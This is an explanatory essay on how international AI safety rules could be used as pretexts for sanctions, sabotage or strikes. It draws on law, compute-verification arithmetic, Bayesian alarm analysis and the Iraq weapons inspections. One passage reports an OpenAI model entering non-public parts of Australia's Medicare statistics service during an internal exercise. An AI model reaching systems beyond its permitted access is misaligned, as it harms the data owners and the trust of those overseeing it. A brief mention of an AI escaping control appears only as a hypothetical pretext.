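# How international AI safety norms could become pretexts for coercion and sabotage

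## What counts as a pretext, and which AI rules exist today

International AI safety norms are rules and shared expectations among states about how governments and companies may build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the rules are still proposals. Some would limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Others would keep people in charge of AI in weapons, or require developers to test powerful systems and contain them. Supporters want these rules because an AI accident, or a military conflict that AI escalates faster than people can follow, could harm countries that had no part in causing it.

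Any international AI safety rule gives governments something new to accuse each other of breaking. The accuser may then turn to coercion, meaning pressure to change a rival's conduct, from sanctions to force, or to sabotage, meaning covert or unacknowledged damage to the rival's AI programme. Some accusations will be true and some will be honest mistakes. Others will be pretexts for aims that have little to do with AI, as critics still say of the weapons claims used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

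### Pretext, good-faith error and mixed motive

A pretext is a stated reason for an action that is not the actor's real reason. Even a true accusation can be a pretext. For example, a government may catch a rival in a real breach after it has already decided to cripple the rival's AI industry and is waiting for an excuse. A government that acts because it believes a false accusation is making a good-faith error instead. Inspectors can find out whether a breach took place, but their findings are much weaker evidence of the accuser's motive.

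Governments usually have more than one reason for what they do, so many cases are mixed. One test is whether the government would have acted without the accusation. If it would have imposed the sanctions anyway, the accusation was a pretext; otherwise the accusation mattered, even if commercial advantage made the decision easier. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. There are both security and commercial arguments for this policy, so nobody can tell from the policy alone which of them motivated it.

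Secrecy makes it harder to tell a pretext from a sincere accusation, because to outsiders an accuser protecting an intelligence source looks much like one with no evidence. Officials who want a confrontation also tend to read ambiguous satellite images as proof, and may do so honestly. An analyst may believe a report while the minister who quotes it does not. The accused state has good reason to call the charge a pretext whether or not it is guilty, so its protest is weak evidence either way.

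### Four tests of conduct

Since motive is out of sight, later sections judge accusers by what they do, using four questions.

An accusation may be a pretext if the government making it keeps changing its reasons but not the action it demands. A sincere accuser narrows or withdraws an allegation that inspectors have contradicted. Shifting reasons can have an innocent explanation, though, because it is hard to prove that something does not exist, and a state that once hid a programme may be hiding it again.

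One test for a pretext is whether the accuser treats its allies the same way. If it calls a training run of a given size intolerable in a rival's data centre, it should at least object to the same run in a friendly country or at home. The accuser may answer that the same capability is safer with some owners than with others. That can be a reasonable view, but it is a complaint about who owns the technology, and a government that holds it should not claim to be objecting to a broken rule.

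One sign of a pretext is an accuser's refusal to accept independent inspection, share evidence with the inspectors or give them time to finish. Refusal is a weaker sign where delay would be dangerous or where the inspectorate has leaked secrets before.

One test for a pretext is whether the action matches the alleged breach. A government worried about one training run can demand that the run stop. If it demands regime change, or keeps its sanctions in place after the run has ended, the breach no longer explains its actions.

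A failed test makes pretext more likely but does not prove it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer initially thinks one accusation in four is a pretext, and that pretextual accusers refuse inspection 80 per cent of the time and sincere ones 40 per cent. A refusal then doubles the odds of pretext from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises the probability from 25 to 40 per cent. Failing four tests would not double the odds four times, because failures tend to occur together. A government that distrusts the inspectors, for example, will probably both turn them away and ignore their findings.

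### What the law asks of an accuser

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to maintain or restore peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

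Lawyers disagree over whether a state may defend itself before an attack begins. Those who think it may usually rely on the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing excessive. Under this test a state may carry out a pre-emptive strike against an imminent attack, but not a preventive strike against a threat that might arise later. A rival's training run is hard to fit into Webster's formula, because even a very large run produces a capability that nobody has yet used against anyone, and exceeding a limit on compute is not an armed attack.

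The main text on responses short of force is the set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. The articles cover countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach a duty to another state but are lawful because that state committed a breach first. The injured state must aim to bring the violator back into compliance, not to punish it. Except in urgent cases, it must first call on the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and free of force. The Commission added in its commentary that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may bear responsibility if the assessment is wrong, even if it acted in good faith.

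Sabotage is hard to reconcile with these conditions, because a state that acts in secret can hardly give notice. The British attorney general argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice, and this is still disputed. Economic pressure is much easier to justify. Lawyers call an unfriendly act that breaches no legal duty retorsion, and a state may resort to it even if the other side has done nothing wrong. Unless a trade agreement forbids it, a government may refuse to sell advanced chips and cite AI safety, trade rivalry, or no reason at all. A pretext for such a refusal misleads allies and voters, but the refusal would have been lawful without it.

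### From signal to action

An accusation usually begins with a signal, such as a satellite image of a new data centre, an unexplained purchase of chips, or an intrusion from a laboratory's network. A government decides that the signal shows a breach and tells the other state privately, or goes to an international body or the press. The accuser then judges its own case, unless a treaty inspectorate can examine the claim. The action that follows can range from a request for an explanation to an air strike.

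An event in June 2026 shows how little time there might be for the middle steps. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the database had belonged to China, officials there would have seen an American company's system inside a government network and would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

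### The rules that exist in December 2026

No treaty limits how much compute a state may devote to AI, so no international body verifies such a limit. Existing compute thresholds are set in regional or domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit used to measure the size of a training run). That threshold imposes duties on companies that offer models in the European market, but it gives the EU no claim against the Chinese or US government.

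The two leading AI powers have only political understandings with each other, which Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached at summits in the autumn of 2026 and which commit neither side to any limits. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official wordings, which nearly match. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "AI" and "in November". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

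The United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel without defining an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left the term open, although American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to report. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Without agreed reporting requirements, either government could also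 accuse the other of concealment for staying silent.

Little is on record about the US-China AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place in September, within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next session to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary included no such list of topics.

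It is doubtful that the November session took place. A week before the leaders met again, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the session. Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still describes the session as scheduled for that month. No joint text, incident definition or testing arrangement from it has been made public.

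The leaders met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The best-known result is an understanding on military AI, which rests on the American account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, as quoted by AsiaOne, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule is broader than the other two. A system that picks targets for a single drone without human supervision would break it but might well comply with the others. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control", but does not mention military use, the dialogue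 or the incident channel. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting. Xi and President Joe Biden made a more specific commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Stronger rules look unlikely soon. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced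 AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Under international law, a state may take countermeasures only in response to the breach of a legal obligation. A government that failed to report an AI incident, or let a drone swarm choose its own targets, would have broken a political promise, but that would not by itself justify countermeasures. Other governments could still cite the broken promise as their public reason for sanctions that are lawful without a prior breach.

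### Compute, weapons and safety as grounds for accusation

A limit on compute would allow the most specific accusations. Data centres are large buildings with heavy power connections, and a state can watch them with national technical means, meaning its own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one for customers. But the dispute is about a quantity, so records could settle it. If an accuser names a site and a number, the claim could prove false, so observers can fairly ask whether the accuser revises it.

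The Shenzhen understanding on military AI concerns a decision inside an armed force, which leaves almost no outward trace. A strike that an officer approved does the same damage as one that nobody approved. The accused state could clear itself only by opening targeting logs and command procedures that every military guards, so an accuser can safely welcome an inspection, knowing the other side will never allow it. The accuser's support for inspection is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity. A better test is whether it holds its allies to the same standard, because many armed forces are automating the same functions.

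Safety rules are the loosest. States have no agreed measure of adequate testing or containment, and accidents happen at leading laboratories in more than one country, so an accuser can nearly always find something to cite and choose whom to blame. But the accuser must also connect a company's failure to a government. Under the law of state responsibility, a private firm's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state instructs, directs or controls it. Otherwise the accuser must argue that the state neglected a duty to prevent harm from its territory, and what that duty requires for AI is unsettled.

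Yet a safety allegation could also be the strongest pretext for a strike. A government that says a rival's AI system is about to escape control can claim the urgency that Webster's test for self-defense requires, and urgency is also the accepted excuse for skipping notice and negotiation. Inspectors would have no time to check the claim before the strike.

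## How an ambiguous signal becomes an alleged violation

A signal such as an unexplained purchase of chips does not by itself show a breach. To allege one, an intelligence agency has to guess at things it cannot see. The accused state can usually correct the guess only by opening its computers to a rival.

### Why a charge is easy to make and hard to disprove

AI chips serve civilian and military work equally well. The same cluster can run a chatbot and plan an army's supply routes, and the two uses look much the same from outside the building. Size is a poor guide to military purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the American think tank RAND, point out that small models are often enough for narrow military uses.

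Ambiguous signals are harder to resolve at secret sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop states from building AI far more capable than people. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects such AI to cause human extinction if it arrives too soon. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, so their draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Governments might refuse to sign without that concession, but inspectors would then have the least evidence to clear the sites that rivals suspect most.

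Training, which creates or changes a model, can also look like inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. MIRI's draft limits training and leaves most inference alone, so an accuser has to tell them apart. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that data traffic inside a server would distinguish them, because both benefit from splitting a job among chips.

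Electricity use is a better clue to AI training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rhythm. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of permitted work. But the method detects the rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. The study also had no measurements from a real data centre.

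A fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year because engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^23 in two years and 10^22 in a little over four. A state could then obey the limit and still build the models it was meant to prevent, and its rivals would accuse it of bad faith. MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms and letting a technical body lower the limits. In urgent cases, the body could lower them immediately for up to thirty days. A training run that was legal when it started could then become a violation before it finished.

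Governments have no numerical threshold for "human control" or "unsafe" to argue about. Suppose an officer approves fifty targets proposed by an AI system, spending ten seconds on each. Her government can truthfully report that a human made every decision, and a rival can plausibly answer that she only pressed a button. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate.

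Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to stop work on any model posing "unmanageable" security risks. They add that existing tests of AI risk are limited, and that a test score may not capture the harm a rule is meant to prevent. An accuser could therefore call the tests inadequate even if the accused state's models passed them all.

### One thousand chips for thirty days

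A limit on compute can be stated as a number. MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. States would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and get inspectors' approval before starting. The draft's unit of capacity is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) in the FP16 number format.

Suppose analysts find an undeclared building with 1,000 such chips and watch it for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. With the speed rounded to 990 TFLOP/s, the most the chips could have done is:

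1,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

No cluster reaches its maximum computing speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the maximum that they achieve is called utilisation. The chips performed about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was 30 per cent, which is under the ban's threshold, and 1.3 × 10^24 if it was 50 per cent, which is over it. They exceeded the threshold if utilisation was above 39 per cent, but nobody outside the building can see what it was.

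Sensors inside the building might not settle the question either. Baker and colleagues know of no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements. They estimate that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. The building would have done 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in the month at 1 per cent utilisation, and 2.3 × 10^24 at 90 per cent.

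Whether inspectors find a violation also depends on the number format and the kind of work. An H100 runs about twice as fast in FP8, a coarser format that MIRI's estimates assume. Under the draft, inspectors would count either the operations performed or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so the faster format gives a higher total. Further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the chips would pass in about four days at 30 per cent utilisation.

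| What the chips did for 30 days | At 30% utilisation | At 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one new model in FP16 | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP: legal with approval | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP: banned |
| Trained one new model in FP8 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP: banned | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP: banned |
| Retrained one older model in FP16 | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP: banned | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP: banned |
| Ran finished models for customers | No training limit applies | No training limit applies |

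Even an exact total might not settle the matter, because the ban applies to each training run, not to a building's monthly output. Two new models at 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP each add up to 1.3 × 10^24, but neither breaks the ban. The accuser could still claim that the two runs were really one. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state can easily split a large job into innocent-looking pieces, since it is in effect the only customer for its own chips.

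MIRI's draft would require the state in this example to declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, so hiding a site with 1,000 is a violation whatever the chips were doing. But the accuser may use this provable violation to persuade others that the banned run also took place, which it cannot prove. The draft would make this easier because it says unauthorised AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A disputed estimate of how heavily the chips were used could then become a finding about the accused government's intentions.

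Opening its records might not clear the state either. Inspectors could ask for a list of the work done and check whether it explains all the hours the chips ran. To stop cheats from hiding a secret run behind claims of inefficiency, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that operators are highly efficient. Suppose the state honestly declares all its work, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP done at 30 per cent utilisation, and the inspectors assume 50 per cent. The declared work then explains only 60 per cent of the chips' time, and the rest looks like a secret run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

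### What an alarm is worth

When a monitoring system flags a site, the probability of a violation depends on both the system's accuracy and how likely a violation seemed beforehand. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites.

One observer initially believes that 1 per cent of such sites break the rules. Out of 1,000 sites, she expects the system to flag nine of the ten violators and about 50 of the 990 compliant sites. Only nine of those 59 or so alarms would be genuine, so she sees a 15 per cent chance that any given alarm indicates a violation. Another observer initially believes that 10 per cent of sites break the rules. He expects 90 genuine alarms and 45 false ones, so he sees a 67 per cent chance of a violation from the same alarm.

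Under Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 90/5, or 18. The first observer's odds go from 1:99 to 18:99, and the second's from 1:9 to 18:9.

Neither observer has made a mistake. Their starting estimates may come from years of dealing with the accused state, and no sensor reading can show which estimate was right. An accuser can exploit this by feigning suspicion. Other governments can ask what estimate the accuser would use for an ally with the same chips and record, and why.

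False alarms give a government looking for an excuse a choice of targets. If a monitoring system wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites and watches 200 of them, it will produce about ten false alarms, and the government can publish whichever one suits it. To judge the accusation, outsiders need to know how many sites the government watched and how many alarms it ignored.

Continuous monitoring would increase the number of alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to a single Nvidia chip and fitted a detector to recordings of its permitted work. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm on one chip is too little data to establish a rate, but if every chip in the 1,000-chip building had the same rate, inspectors would face more than 100 false alarms an hour.

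Kimpson also left some permitted work out of the reference recordings, as a careless inspector might. The detector then stayed in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was actually idle. Inspectors would soon notice such a fault, but a government that wanted a pretext could cite the alarms without mentioning the cause.

A second alarm based on independent evidence would raise the first observer's estimate from 15 to 77 per cent, but another alarm from the same meter might barely change it, because a harmless process that sets off the meter on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday.

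### How much evidence is enough

Whether to act on a 15 per cent chance depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a violation, L_F the loss from acting against an innocent state, and L_M the loss from missing a real violation. A government that acts has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_F, and one that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L_M. Acting is the better choice when p × L_M is larger than (1 − p) × L_F, which rearranges to:

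p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a government should act only when a violation is more likely than not. If missing a violation is nine times worse, a 10 per cent probability is enough, and both observers would act on the alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if it is a million times worse, the threshold is about one in a million. As L_M grows towards the loss of everyone alive, the probability required falls towards zero.

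If an observer's threshold for acting is very low, even a clean result may not protect the accused state. The system misses one violation in ten, so if it raises no alarm, the second observer's estimate of the probability of a violation falls only from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If his threshold is 1 per cent, he should still act.

AI rules are especially vulnerable to this reasoning because many supporters defend them as a way to prevent human extinction. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of any outside state building a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their draft would permit force on "credible evidence", without specifying a required probability.

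But L_M should be the expected loss from missing this particular breach, which may be far smaller than the worst outcome the treaty exists to prevent. At 50 per cent utilisation in FP16, the 1,000 chips performed 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by an estimate in the MIRI paper. MIRI's defence is that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that better algorithms keep getting more out of each operation. This is a good argument for setting the limit low, but a much weaker one for setting L_M as if every run slightly above the limit would end the world.

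### The one percent doctrine

US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly proposed a very low threshold for action in November 2001. The journalist Ron Suskind described the occasion in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, an interview about his book of the same name. CIA director George Tenet had told Cheney that Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty". He added that the issue was the response, not the analysis or the weight of evidence.

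A 1 per cent threshold is not absurd in itself. In the formula, it means that missing the threat would be 99 times as bad as responding wrongly. If the threat is a nuclear weapon in terrorists' hands and the response is something like detaining a few scientists, the true ratio might be higher still. The problem is treating the threat as a certainty. A government that does this need not weigh the harm of being wrong, so it could justify invading a country as easily as questioning a suspect. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* objected that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard.

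No government could consistently follow the doctrine of treating a 1 per cent threat as a certainty, because there are too many such threats. According to Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the Bush administration did not treat all of them that way. Something besides probability must have determined which ones it acted on, perhaps a sensible judgment about the downsides of acting or a wish to confront a particular enemy. A government with either motive could cite the doctrine, which makes it a convenient pretext.

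The doctrine also contradicts itself when the response is dangerous. If bombing a Chinese data centre had a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, a government would have to treat that war as a certainty too. In the formula, L_F would then be enormous as well, and if it equalled L_M, the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

The simple formula also favours force too much because it assumes that acting against a real violator causes no loss and always works. Suppose a strike causes a loss of C whether or not the accusation is true, and stops a real violation with probability q. The government should then strike only if p > C / (q × L_M). If the loss from a strike is a quarter of the loss from a missed violation, and the strike has an even chance of working, the probability of a violation must be above 50 per cent. If C is greater than q × L_M, the government should not strike even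 when it is certain of a violation.

### When weak evidence is reason enough

Some threats do warrant action on weak evidence. A column on the doctrine in ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that a chance below 1 per cent is sometimes enough. Airports clear terminals over unattended bags, nearly all of them harmless, because a wrongful evacuation wastes only a few hours. In London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes that many people think Cheney's approach is the only way to deal with unlikely but enormous threats. They have a point about secret AI projects, since a careful violator destroys the evidence, and a government that waits for proof may get it only when the dangerous model exists.

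A government can wait longer when the cluster is smaller. At 50 per cent utilisation, the 1,000 chips need about 23 days to reach the ban's limit. MIRI's draft would give an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the treaty's council had ordered an inspection. Unless the council was slow to agree, inspectors could arrive before the run broke the ban. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the same limit in under six hours, too fast for any inspection. However, Scher and colleagues think clusters of that size are easy to find, so governments could monitor them in advance. They call it "unclear" whether clusters of 1,000 chips are easy to find.

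Weak evidence can also justify a mild response without justifying a violent one. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps that inspectors could take after an ambiguous finding: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious site, using more intrusive checks, and demanding that the chips stay off during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties. Each response has its own L_F and so its own threshold. The losses in this table are invented, with the loss from a missed violation set at 10,000.

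| Response | Loss if the state is innocent | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 0.01% |
| Inspect the site | 10 | 0.1% |
| Demand that the chips be switched off | 100 | 1% |
| Bomb the site | 10,000 | 50% |

On these figures, the observer who puts the chance of a violation at 15 per cent should demand that the chips be switched off, but should not bomb the site. The observer at 67 per cent passes the threshold for bombing, but only because the formula compares bombing with doing nothing. If switching off the chips would stop the run, bombing the site would add danger without preventing anything more. If the accused state refused to switch them off, that should raise the observer's estimate of the probability of a violation. The size of the increase depends on how often innocent states refuse, and a state running its hospitals or air defences on the same chips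 would have good reason to refuse.

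## Iraq, from weapons inspections to invasion

A state that turns weapons inspectors away looks guilty. Iraq did so repeatedly in the 1990s, although for most of that decade it no longer had the weapons that other governments thought it was hiding. The main public reason the United States and Britain gave for invading in March 2003 was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

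### Disarmament after the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out the following February. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear-weapons material and its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. It then had to let international inspectors destroy or remove them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and could inspect places Iraq had not declared.

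The Council also banned imports from Iraq, chiefly oil, until it agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Iraq had to satisfy the most suspicious of them. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq could therefore expect little reward for fully disclosing its weapons programs.

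UNSCOM largely disarmed Iraq. UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and all of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

Iraq cheated from the start. It declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 but kept 85 others, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 it admitted keeping some weapons but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It also declared no biological weapons and, according to the Arms Control Association, denied for four years that it had a biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected in 1995.

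The secret destruction turned out to be largely real. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But Iraq had broken its duty to destroy weapons under international supervision, and inspectors were left to count fragments. For example, Iraq said it had melted down 15,900 empty munitions, which UNSCOM could not confirm, according to an account of the inspections kept by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

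### The breakdown of 1998

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its routine monitoring in October. On 11 November Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM, withdrew his staff. He told reporters that he had acted on a "strong recommendation" from the US government, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Executive Chairman of UNSCOM* (1998). Three days later Iraq promised to cooperate fully, and the inspectors then returned.

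A month later, the two inspectorates reached different conclusions about whether Iraq had kept that promise. The IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated as much as its nuclear inspectors needed, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's later investigation of the war. In *The Iraq Crisis*, Butler (1998) reported that most monitoring visits had gone ahead with Iraq's help. But Iraq had handed over only one of the twelve sets of documents he had requested, and it had added new conditions for entering a Baath Party headquarters where, he wrote, UNSCOM had solid evidence of banned material. He concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully. This was fair, since Iraq had promised full cooperation, but it did not show that Iraq had any banned weapons.

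American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four days from 16 December, in a campaign called Operation Desert Fox. It began the day after Butler submitted his report and before the Security Council had decided how to respond to it. Critics accused Butler of writing the report to suit Washington, but he replied that it "danced to no one's tune", according to the Acronym Institute. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that one principal target on the first evening was Saddam Hussein's sleeping quarters. That strike is easier to explain as an attempt to weaken or kill him than as an attempt to destroy chemical weapons. The Iraq Liberation Act, a US law passed that autumn, had made his removal official American policy.

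### Spying through the inspectors

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM had asked for some of the agencies' help because it wanted to learn how Iraq hid weapons. To do that, it needed to listen to the units that hid them, which also protected Saddam. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment into Iraq to record the units' coded messages. They delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

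The United States gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, as Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains. The newspapers, citing sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, reported that the information had helped Washington choose targets for Desert Fox. American officials called the intelligence a by-product of legitimate inspections, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. The officials also blamed Iraq for having the same institutions guard both the weapons and the regime.

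That defence does not cover a second operation, which *The Washington Post* reported in March. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. The American technicians who installed the transmission equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House and State Department would not comment on the *Post*'s report. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had not known about the operation.

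Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, went further and claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News noted that he did not offer proof for all his claims. A White House aide told Time, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." Iraq had agreed to weapons inspections, which always involve spying in a sense because inspectors look for things the host wants to hide, but it had not agreed to let a hostile government use them to find its president.

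So Iraq's complaint about espionage was true, but Iraq was also still refusing to hand over documents that had nothing to do with its president's safety. American spying had given the accused state a strong pretext of its own for resisting inspections. For almost four years, no inspector entered Iraq to look for banned weapons under the UN's disarmament mandate.

A UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Springer reports that the panel also wanted inspectors to be UN employees where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. He accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them his inspectors' findings in return.

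### How the burden of proof moved to Iraq

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US President George W. Bush focused on Iraq, and in September 2002 he told the United Nations that the country must disarm or face action. On 8 November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441* (2002), which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply, and required a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within thirty days. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

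The Council promised to meet and "consider" any such breach and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences", but it did not say who could decide on war. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* describes the text as a compromise. France and Russia had feared that the original American and British wording would make it too easy to start a war and give the Council too small a role. The United States and Britain later argued that the Council's 1990 authorisation of force had never expired, and that a material breach of the ceasefire revived it. Under that theory, the legality of war could depend on whether Iraq had cooperated enough.

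Iraq now had a difficult declaration to write. Listing weapons would mean admitting to eleven years of lying, but Washington would call the declaration false if it listed none. Iraq's 7 December declaration listed no weapons and repeated old information, so both inspectors and accusers found it inadequate.

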